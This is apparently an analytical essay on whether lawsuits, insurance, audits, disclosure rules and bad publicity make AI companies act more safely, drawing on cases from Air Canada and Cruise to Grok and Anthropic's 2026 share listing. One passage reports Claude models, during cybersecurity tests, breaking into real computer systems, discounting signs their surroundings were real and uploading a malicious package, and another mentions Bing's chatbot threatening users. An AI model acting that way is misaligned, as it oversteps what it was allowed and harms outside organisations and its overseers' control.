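Verdicts against social media companies give a rough idea of the sums at stake. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed Meta and YouTube for harming her as a child. That equals about four hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. That equals about ten days of OpenAI's revenue. If all eight states won as much from OpenAI, the total would be $3 billion, or 23% of its 2025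 revenue. The states' laws and evidence differ, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows why a company might fear the states more than the families. States can seek a penalty for each violation, and a chatbot's violations can run into the thousands.

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, more than that hypothetical award to any one state, to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its revenue was then running at just over $5 billion a year, so the settlement cost it more than three months' revenue. Unlike a grieving family, the authors could sue as a single group and didn't have to prove how much each of them had lost, because copyright law sets minimum damages for each work. The settlement came to about $3,000 for each of about half a million books.

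OpenAI changed ChatGPT before any verdict. Within about a week of the Raine suit, it promised parental controls, which it released at the end of September 2025. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages from their behaviour to apply stricter settings to teenagers. The following month it withdrew GPT-4o, the model involved in many of the complaints, from ChatGPT, saying that few people still chose it.

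The timing of the parental controls strongly suggests that the lawsuit played some part in them. But Congress and federal regulators were also asking questions that September, and the publicity may have mattered more than any damages OpenAI expected to pay. When a child is injured, there is an identifiable victim and a log of the conversation. Harms without such evidence are unlikely to produce the same response.

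### Companies that answer for their chatbots

Courts have found it easier to hold companies responsible for chatbots on their own websites. Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died, and it told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. When Moffatt complained to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled for Moffatt in February 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

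The award was C$812 with interest and fees, little more than a second of Air Canada's revenue. Even if 10,000 passengers had won the same amount, the total would have been about 0.04% of a year's revenue, and most people misled about a discount will never file a claim. The embarrassment probably hurt the company more. The ruling made news around the world, and the chatbot seemed to be gone when the technology site Ars Technica looked for it shortly afterwards.

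Developers have done better than deployers when their chatbots invent things. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes and the journalist hadn't believed the story. Air Canada, by contrast, had to pay for its chatbot's error even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, because the tribunal saw no reason why a passenger should have to check one part of the site against another.

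Deployers could in principle pass the cost back to the developer, as in Tsoy's model, where a safer system earns its developer a higher fee. But developers' standard contracts commonly cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under that cap, a deployer that spends $200,000 a year on a model and loses $5 million through the model's errors would recover at most 4% of the loss. The deployer can still refuse to renew, and a large customer may negotiate better terms.

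Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, a listed company that supplies applicant-screening software to many employers, alleging discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 she allowed older applicants to join a collective claim. The plaintiffs have not yet proved discrimination. But if the agency argument succeeds, a supplier could face claims from everyone its software rejected, while each employer would face claims only from its own applicants.

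### How insurance changes the incentive

As Shavell argued, insurance keeps a company careful only if the insurer can observe its precautions and base the price on them. Cyber insurers often ask whether a company uses multi-factor login, and charge more or refuse cover if it doesn't. Being careful then saves the company money every year, including years when nothing goes wrong.

In the earlier spending example, where the possible harm is $1,000 million, the effect of insurance depends heavily on what the insurer can observe. Suppose that victims always discover the harm and sue successfully, and that reputation plays no part. A fair premium equals the chance of harm times the amount the insurer would have to pay.

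| Arrangement | Company worth $10,000 million | Company worth $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | Spends $46.1 million, 2% risk | Spends $27.7 million, 5% risk |
| Insurer observes precautions and prices them | Spends $46.1 million, 2% risk | Spends $46.1 million, 2% risk |
| Insurer can't observe precautions | Spends nothing, 20% risk | Spends nothing, 20% risk |

A well-informed insurer would charge a careful company $20 million and a careless one $200 million. Such insurance would make the smaller company safer, but the company wouldn't buy it voluntarily. Without insurance, its precautions and expected losses would cost $47.7 million, while with insurance, its precautions and premium would cost $66.1 million. It would buy the policy only if the law required it or if business customers insisted that their suppliers carry insurance.

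For years, most business policies didn't mention AI. An ordinary liability policy that covered injuries in general arguably covered those caused by a chatbot, and the insurer charged nothing extra because it had never asked about chatbots. This arrangement is close to the one in the worst row of the table.

Insurers began to close this gap in late 2025. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest applies to general liability policies and removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy. A narrower exclusion removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third applies to policies that cover products after a company has sold them.

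In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. Berkley's was the broadest, barring claims over any actual or alleged use of AI, and was intended for policies that protect directors and professional firms. A director without that protection might have to pay personally if shareholders sued over an AI failure, which would give her more reason to ask about safety than the company's own losses do.

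Insurers mainly fear that many claims will arrive at once. A broker at Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a $400 million loss at one company, but not a single AI failure that caused thousands of losses. Insurers can predict the yearly total for fires because fires in different towns are mostly independent, but thousands of businesses that run the same AI model may all suffer from the same fault on the same day.

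Whether an exclusion strengthens deterrence depends on what it replaces and on who loses the cover. If a company can pay for the harm itself, replacing unpriced insurance with none cuts its risk from 20% to 2% (the bottom and top rows of the table). Alphabet and Microsoft could pay for the harm in almost any lawsuit. A small deployer also becomes more careful than it was with unpriced cover, but it still ignores any harm beyond what it can pay, and its victims may go uncompensated. An exclusion also makes a small deployer less careful than a policy that rewards precautions would.

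Some insurers have started to offer policies of that kind. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover for chatbot errors, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It assesses each customer's system before offering cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, wrote a safety standard for AI agents and offered up to $50 million of cover to companies whose agents pass its tests. Such policies would price precautions much as the middle row of the table assumes, provided that the tests predict real failures. It will take years to find out whether they do, because insurers have so few past claims to learn from.

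The largest developers need far more cover than that. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although some of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. It also reported that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for future claims. Even $300 million would pay a fifth of a settlement like Anthropic's. OpenAI would have to pay the rest itself, so it keeps most of its incentive to avoid a very large claim, whatever its insurers decide.

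## Do companies make their AI safer because of these costs?

Companies often make an AI system safer after it has caused a scandal, but there is much less evidence that the prospect of a scandal makes them careful beforehand. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT after the Raine suit, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s after Megan Garcia sued. These changes are examples of repair, made once a harm had come to light, rather than deterrence, in which a company takes care beforehand because it expects harm to damage its reputation or finances.

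The claim that markets keep AI companies careful is mostly about deterring harm before it happens. Fixing a product after it has hurt someone protects only later users, and after a catastrophe the fix may come too late for everyone. A company can also fix problems very well and still release dangerous products, if it finds that responding to complaints is cheaper than looking for problems first.

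Case reports show repair far better than deterrence, because when a precaution works, there is no harm to report. In the earlier spending example, a company with an expected cost of $400 million cut its risk of causing a serious harm from 20% to 5%. If 100 companies did the same, there would be about 5 serious harms instead of 20. Journalists would write about the 5 that happened, so someone who read only the case reports might conclude that expected costs deter no one, even though they had prevented about 15 serious harms.

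Observers can easily mistake other motives for deterrence. A company may test its products carefully because the law requires it, because its engineers take pride in their work, or because customers want a product that works. To detect deterrence, researchers have to compare companies that face different costs or find out what managers were thinking before anything went wrong, and evidence of either kind is rare.

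### Naming companies in an audit

The best available comparison comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test used pictures of members of parliament from African and European countries, and all three programs made by far the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. The companies received the results on 19 December 2017, with no companies named, and the New York Times named them on 9 February 2018.

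*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the first audit's test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on all faces, May 2017 | Errors on all faces, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
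| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% | Not measured | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% | Not measured | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions. IBM did so 66 days after it received the results, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, still had error rates for these women about as high as the named companies' had been a year earlier.

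Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse starting point. IBM also released its new version so quickly that it may have started some of the work before the audit. Still, all three companies the audit named made large improvements to what it had criticised, which would be a surprising coincidence if the audit had no effect.

Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit did not name, provide a small test of deterrence. From 9 February, anyone selling this kind of software could see what an audit was likely to find and how the press would report it. The two companies then had 193 days before the second test, slightly more than Microsoft had needed to fix its product. Kairos had even commented publicly on the first audit. If fear of being audited next were a strong motive, their error rates in August should have been much lower than they were.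 Two companies are too few to settle the question, but the result suggests that a public audit influences the companies it names much more than the rest of the industry.

A company under this pressure also has a reason to improve the published number more than the product. IBM announced that its new version made errors on only 3.5% of darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. IBM had counted only cases where its program was more than 99% confident. Fixing one task also didn't fix related tasks. A later US government study tested 189 face recognition algorithms on whether two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

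Fixing the software was also fairly easy for the companies, because the new versions were more accurate overall and therefore better products. Companies find it harder to make changes that lose sales. Three did so in June 2020, but only under pressure from nationwide protests against police racism. IBM left the face recognition market altogether, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to the police until there was a federal law regulating it.

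### What usually follows an incident

Most chatbot failures that reach the press lead to no visible change in the product. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 whose conversation text was public. The main harm to the deployer was reputational damage in about 59 cases (87%), legal liability in about seven, and financial loss in only two, one of which was Bard's mistake about the telescope.

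About a fifth of the reputational cases had severe consequences, and the deployer often took the system offline. Across all 68 incidents, deployers shut down 12% of the systems, patched 19% and made no operational change to the remaining 69%.

These figures support the claim less than they appear to. Le Jeune and colleagues mostly use "reputational damage" to mean bad publicity, which may not reduce a company's value. Severe damage is also linked to withdrawal partly by definition, because they rated an incident as severe if it attracted negative coverage in major international media, caused a large fall in the share price, or forced the deployer to withdraw or urgently modify the system. So we can't infer from the figures how often bad publicity leads to withdrawal.

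The 69% could be too high or too low. Companies sometimes fix a problem without announcing it, which an outsider would record as no change. But the figure covers only incidents that became public, and if publicity prompts companies to act, they presumably act even less often when nobody notices.

Le Jeune and colleagues, who work at a company that tests AI systems, also checked whether safety filters would have caught the 68 conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, flagged 61 when given a list of things to look for, but it also flagged 5 of the harmless versions they had written for comparison. The list came from the same incidents, which made them easier to detect. Even so, by 2025 a deployer worried about its reputation could probably have prevented many such failures with a fairly simple check, though a standard filter alone would have prevented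 few.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that covers the responses of governments and courts as well as companies. The researchers took one news article for each of 9,705 entries from three databases of AI incidents, and used a language model to list what anyone had done in response. The model found no response, or no real AI incident, in 2,803 articles. The researchers sorted 6,893 of the others into types.

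Courts, police or regulators acted in 34% to 45% of the classified entries, depending on the database. Someone restricted or withdrew the system in 20% to 25%. Payments and commercial restrictions, such as removal from an app store, appeared in 13% to 16%. If entries without a reported response are included, the system was restricted or withdrawn in only 14% to 18%.

Open denial appeared in 3% to 4% of the classified entries. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that the true figure is probably higher, because a company that says nothing rarely generates an article. News coverage also favours lawsuits over engineering work. The study records what people announced, but not whether they did it or whether it helped. By design, it excludes anything a company did before the incident, so it contains no evidence about deterrence.

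One episode in the data shows how quickly a regulator can get a company to fix problems. In 2023, after a breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment details, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, corrected several of the violations and restored access that spring. It maintained throughout that it had complied with the law.

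### Tay and Cruise

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a teenager and learned from the people it talked to. Users soon got it to post racist abuse and deny the Holocaust. Microsoft took it down within a day and apologised on 25 March. The financial cost was negligible, since Tay was an experiment with no paying customers and Microsoft's share price barely moved.

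Tay affected what Microsoft built next. Its following chatbot, Zo, steered away from politics and religion, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later said that Tay had greatly influenced the company's approach to AI. Seven years after Tay, Microsoft released a public preview of a Bing chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. The chatbot told a journalist that it loved him and threatened other users, and ten days after the launch Microsoft limited conversations to five turns. This failure was different from Tay's, so Microsoft may have learned to prevent the specific embarrassment it had already suffered. But it was still discovering problems from press reports after releasing the product.

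Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had far more to lose. On 2 October 2023, one of its cars hit a pedestrian and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and two days later Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a similar collision. The chief executive resigned that month. In December the company dismissed nine other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff.

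Cruise's fines and settlement were small compared with the $10 billion that General Motors had invested in it. Cruise paid $112,500 to a Californian regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and the $500,000 criminal fine, and it reportedly settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. Together that is at most about $14 million, or 0.14% of the investment. When General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, it blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash may have been only part of the reason.

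The recall quickly fixed a specific fault, but the case is discouraging as evidence about deterrence because Cruise already had strong reasons to be careful. It depended on permits that a regulator could withdraw immediately, and one bad crash could put a huge investment at risk. The car dragged the woman because its software mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. A large expected cost can persuade a company to pay more people to anticipate such situations, but it can't guarantee that any of them will. Cruise's leaders did control how they dealt with regulators, and leaving the dragging out of a report made things much worse.

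### Meta's rules and Grok's pictures

Before anyone complained, Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters published parts of the guidelines on 14 August 2025 and reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said the passages about children were mistakes that contradicted its policies. It had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them.

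This is some of the most direct evidence against deterrence. Meta is a large public company that depends on advertising and had been fighting lawsuits over children's safety for years. It could easily have forbidden these conversations. Perhaps the staff who approved the rules never expected outsiders to read them, or gave more weight to making the chatbots engaging. In terms of the spending model, a reporter's questions made discovery almost certain, and Meta changed the rules before the article appeared.

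The larger changes followed political pressure. A US senator opened an inquiry the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies later that month. At the end of August, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In January 2026, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until a new version was ready. Meta's shares barely reacted to the original article, so the threat of new laws and lawsuits seems more likely to have caused these changes than pressure from investors.

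The Grok case is even harder to reconcile with the claim that these costs make companies improve safety. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs that other users had posted. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that at least 23,000 of the resulting images were child sexual abuse material. X replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Gizmodo asked for comment.

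On 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. It had aimed for $15 billion, and the investors included Fidelity, Nvidia and Cisco (Chowdhry, 2026, *xAI Raises $20 Billion Series E*). Deals of that size take weeks or months to arrange, so most of the investors had probably decided before the pictures became news. The announcement therefore doesn't show that they considered the harm and dismissed it, though none of them is known to have pulled out over it.

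xAI restricted the feature in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which left it open to anyone willing to pay. By then Indonesia and Malaysia were about to block Grok. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, then opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). The same day X said that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes. The sequence suggests that governments mattered more than customers or investors.

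If X's annual revenue was around $3 billion, the largest possible British fine would be about $300 million, or 1.5% of what xAI had just raised. The maximum could be much higher if Ofcom counts the revenue of a larger group.

The fix seems to have been incomplete. Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women in June (International Business Times UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The European Commission, which had opened its own investigation in January, still hadn't reached a decision by early December.

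Vergnolle argues that xAI chose to remove safeguards or never build them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. X had submitted three annual risk reports under EU law without assessing Grok in any of them. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, or roughly 30 to 40 million for each person on that team. Vergnolle is arguing for tougher enforcement, but her facts suggest that xAI expected little trouble.

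In March, French prosecutors said that someone may have deliberately stirred up the deepfakes controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a share listing planned for June, according to eNCA's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value*. By May they had opened a criminal investigation into X and its owner, Elon Musk, according to Davies (2026), *French prosecutors reportedly escalate probe into criminal investigation of Elon Musk*. No court has tested the suspicion. If it is correct, the scandal was worth more to the company as publicity than it was expected to cost, so the financial incentive encouraged harmful behaviour. SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, raised $75 billion in June, a record at the time, while several of these investigations were still open.

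### Holding back in advance

The Grok case also offers weak evidence that deterrence works on other companies. Gizmodo reported that the problem appeared to be far larger on Grok than on other AI tools. Yet Google and OpenAI also offered image generators to enormous numbers of people, under much the same laws, and users must have been just as keen to misuse them. The theory predicts that these companies would be stricter, because a company that sells software to cautious businesses has more to lose from such pictures than one that advertises a "spicy" mode. The people in charge may also simply have disapproved of such pictures.

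Google has said more clearly than any other public company that reputational risk makes it cautious. In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, employees asked whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had developed a chatbot, LaMDA, but had let the public try it only in a very limited form. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, replied that Google had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up because people rely on its answers, so it had to move more conservatively.

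Google's behaviour fits Dean's explanation, although he had an obvious reason to describe its lateness as responsible. Google had a working system but did not release it, and it had a search business that false answers could damage. OpenAI had no such business to protect and released its own system.

Competition soon wore down Google's caution, and by March 2023 it had opened Bard to the public. Its reputation was as valuable as before, but every month of waiting now risked losing users to ChatGPT. Askell and colleagues had predicted this pressure, which has the same effect in the spending model as making safety more expensive. Fear of embarrassment can also misdirect a company's care. Google tuned Gemini to show a range of people, and it drew German soldiers as black and Asian.

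### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has built its brand on safety and spent much of 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had unusually strong reputational reasons to be careful. Between 30 July and 9 September, it disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

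The incidents show that a valuable reputation for safety doesn't prevent basic mistakes, even in work meant to find dangers. They don't show that Anthropic was more careless than its rivals, since Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing an unflattering account of its own product shortly before asking investors for money, but the affected organisations could have gone public themselves, and American law requires a company that sells shares to warn buyers about important risks.

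On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement in which it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also noted that in February the company had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

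The statement is good evidence that people who follow the subject closely disagree about Anthropic's reputation for safety, but it doesn't show much about the cost to the company, because people could sign without cancelling a contract or selling a share. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, so they can't all have wanted the same thing from Anthropic.

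Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed 17% higher on their first day of trading. We can't tell from this rise whether investors cared about the accusation, because an event study needs a record of how a share normally moves, and a newly listed share has none. The rise was ordinary, since American companies' shares have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, and buyers might have paid even more without the statement. The price fell below $83 within a week and was about 45% above $83 by 4 December, but nobody has worked out how much of either movement had to do with safety. The public accusation by prominent scientists didn't stop Anthropic from raising about $81 billion, more than SpaceX's $75 billion in June and, according to the Associated Press, the most in any IPO.

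On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, to give the company time to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably pursue its developers' intended aims). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

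If that is right, the delay is an example of a company taking care before any harm occurred, which case reports rarely record. Amodei presented it in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as part of an argument that developers must pace themselves. The delay also shows that a company can slow down less than two weeks after gaining public shareholders, who had not abandoned it by 4 December.

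Critics have reason to consider the step small. Anthropic chose the length of the delay itself and can end it at any time. The statement's organisers complained of the same weakness when the company dropped its earlier commitments. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the training delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length.

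It is also unclear whether expected costs contributed to the delay. The announcement came 12 days after the statement, and a serious accident would now destroy far more shareholder wealth than before. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of concerns about safety, and might have delayed the model even with no shareholders or critics. Large customers also pay for better security. The motives would be easier to separate if waiting became expensive, for instance if a rival released a much better model before January and Anthropic stood to lose sales by keeping to its schedule.

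## Which harms cost the company little or nothing?

Public companies in the United States must warn their investors when they expect their AI systems to cost them serious money. Their annual reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must list material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and a misleading statement can lead to lawsuits and fines. Researchers can compare these warnings with the harms that occurred to get a rough idea of which harms companies expect to cost them money.

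Under the standard known as financial materiality, a harm to somebody else is material only if it is likely to affect the company's own finances. Defenders of the standard argue that it leaves out little, because harm to others eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. Critics want companies to report their impact on other people even if it never costs the company anything. The defenders' argument is almost the same as the claim that financial pressure keeps AI companies careful, so evidence against one is also evidence against the other.

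### Comparing incidents with warnings

Allmendinger and colleagues sorted AI incidents and companies' warnings to investors into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. A language model did most of the sorting, and its labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages. For the 1,901 incidents where this was possible, the researchers checked whether the company had already warned about that type of risk and whether it did so in its next report.

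Two incidents from November 2024, both involving Alphabet, illustrate the method. In one, Gemini told a student to die. Alphabet had already warned investors about that type of risk, and did so again in its next annual report. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet didn't mention that type of risk in its reports before or after the incident.

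In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either beforehand or in its next report. Filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures (errors, breakdowns and vulnerability to attack), but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and the concentration of power. Companies themselves reported 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%.

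Disclosure has improved a great deal since 2022, except for harms to society.

| Kind of incident | Type of risk not disclosed, earlier period | Type of risk not disclosed, later period |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |
| System failures | 61% (2016–2019) | 19% (2024–2026) |
| Discrimination and toxic content affecting groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (2024 onwards) |
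| Harms to society | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (2024 onwards) |

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the difference to who can make the company pay. A person whose data leaks, or whom an algorithm treats unfairly, can complain, sue or leave, but no particular person can sue over public debate becoming less trustworthy. The figures fit this explanation, as companies failed to disclose the type of risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society as a whole. Tesla, whose driver-assistance failures can kill its own customers, had warned in advance about the type of risk in 93% of its incidents, compared with 41% for Meta.

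### How far the comparison can be trusted

The figure of 2% depends heavily on how broad the categories are. If the 24 types are merged into seven broader groups, filings cover 42% of harms to society, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then also counts as a warning about damage to the news media. If any warning about any AI harm counts, they cover 67%. In both cases, filings still cover a larger share of system failures, but the gap is much smaller.

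The matching also accepts general statements as disclosures of specific risks. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would make things up. Two language models rechecked the matched passages for 94 disclosed incidents, and each classified 89 of the passages as describing the kind of harm that had occurred. But nearly half of those passages described the harm only in general terms.

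A company that warns about many risks will match some incidents by luck. To allow for this, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By luck alone, 54% of system failures would have had an advance warning, and 62% actually did. For harms to society, luck would have produced 29%, but the real figure was 1%. The companies' warnings therefore matched system failures only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and the companies warned of harms to society far too rarely for this to be a coincidence.

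The improvement since 2022 also doesn't show that companies learned from their own incidents. The researchers found 972 cases in which a company started warning about a type of risk. Only 6% followed an incident of that type at the company in the previous year. When a company had an incident of a type it hadn't warned about, it added a warning to its next report only 9% of the time. More than a quarter of the 972 new warnings came in the first three months of 2024, when many companies were filing annual reports after a year of public excitement over ChatGPT.

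The study's most important limit is that it measures what companies disclose, not what incidents cost them. An undisclosed harm may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have paid for it quietly. Allmendinger and colleagues lean towards the first explanation for harms to society, because companies do disclose some of the discrimination and privacy risks that people can sue over. This is plausible, but a company might also fail to disclose a real cost because it was hard to estimate.

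### Warnings that mention no event

Warnings about AI have become routine. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to a count by The Conference Board, a business research group, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues. Stanford Law School's *Material by Design* reports that the number of these companies that mentioned bias in AI rose from 70 to 146 in a year.

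Smaller companies also began to report AI risks. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined more than 30,000 American annual reports and found that the share mentioning AI risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. They most often mentioned legal and competitive risks. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk but didn't mention it in the description of their business. Many of these companies were therefore probably worried about how AI would affect them rather than about harm their own AI might cause.

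Few of these warnings are specific. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies. In 2025, 41.2% of the reports mentioned an AI risk, but only 4.3% did so substantively, which meant describing how the harm could happen and giving concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. For example, a statement that the company had set aside £5 million to bring three systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date would qualify, but a statement that AI regulation might affect its compliance duties would not. This distinction is partly a matter of judgment, and the researchers checked the model against passages labelled by only one person.

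The model flagged only seven of the 9,821 reports as describing harm that had already happened, and when the researchers read the passages, they found that only four did. Jaworski and Sutton suggest several reasons for the vagueness. Annual reports may be a poor place for detail, boards may not yet understand the risks, and companies may mention AI mainly to show regulators that they are aware of it. Companies may also have worked out that being specific invites lawsuits and frightens investors.

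Cybersecurity offers a precedent for risk warnings becoming less informative. Earlier research found that companies that warned about security risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. After the SEC issued guidance on the subject in 2011, companies began to include such warnings regardless of how much risk they faced, and the link weakened.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) used a stricter test than Allmendinger and colleagues. They took 307 incidents at 21 American public companies and searched each company's filings over the following year for the incident itself. The companies specifically described four incidents and, for three more, reported only a legal consequence, such as an investigation. An investor could not have learned of the other 300 (97.7%) from the filings. In 278 of those cases, the company discussed the same kind of technology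 or the same kind of harm, but it discussed both in only 84.

The two studies agree more closely than it appears from their headline figures. In the larger study, half of the incidents were of a type that the company had disclosed, and 1.7% were incidents that companies reported themselves. The second figure is closer to what Chincholikar and Chawla measured.

The few incidents that companies disclosed to investors had mostly led to an entry in the accounts or a legal case. Zillow, a property website, reported about $304 million in charges when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and resell homes. General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, only about 0.3% of GM's annual revenue. Companies disclosed none of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, and none of the 57 errors by generative AI. They disclosed only two of the 42 most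 severe incidents, but there were too few disclosures overall to tell whether severity makes a difference.

Chincholikar and Chawla stress that silence isn't necessarily unlawful, since many of these incidents may not have mattered to investors. If the companies broke no rules, that is discouraging for deterrence, because it means that hundreds of publicly recorded incidents, some severe, did too little financial damage to require disclosure.

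### Misuse with no company to blame

Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents, 43% of which involved deliberate misuse of AI, such as fraud and disinformation. They could match roughly 4% of the misuse incidents to a listed company's filings, compared with about a third of all other incidents, so misuse made up only 8% of the matched incidents.

The main reason is that often nobody knows whose system it was. In 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents (45%), the records list no developer or deployer. A journalist can report that criminals cloned a grandson's voice to rob his grandmother without learning which program they used. It may have been a model that anyone can download. Other incidents are excluded because the company is private or doesn't file reports in the United States.

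The earlier spending model shows how much this weakens the incentive. Suppose there is an 80% chance of the harm becoming known, and investigators trace 55% of harms to the company. That is the share of misuse incidents for which the records name anyone, and it is generous because the databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose too that the company faces a legal penalty of $150 million but no reputational loss, since the victims of fraud are usually strangers to the developer. Its expected cost is then $66 million, below the $100 million at which the model company starts to spend on prevention.

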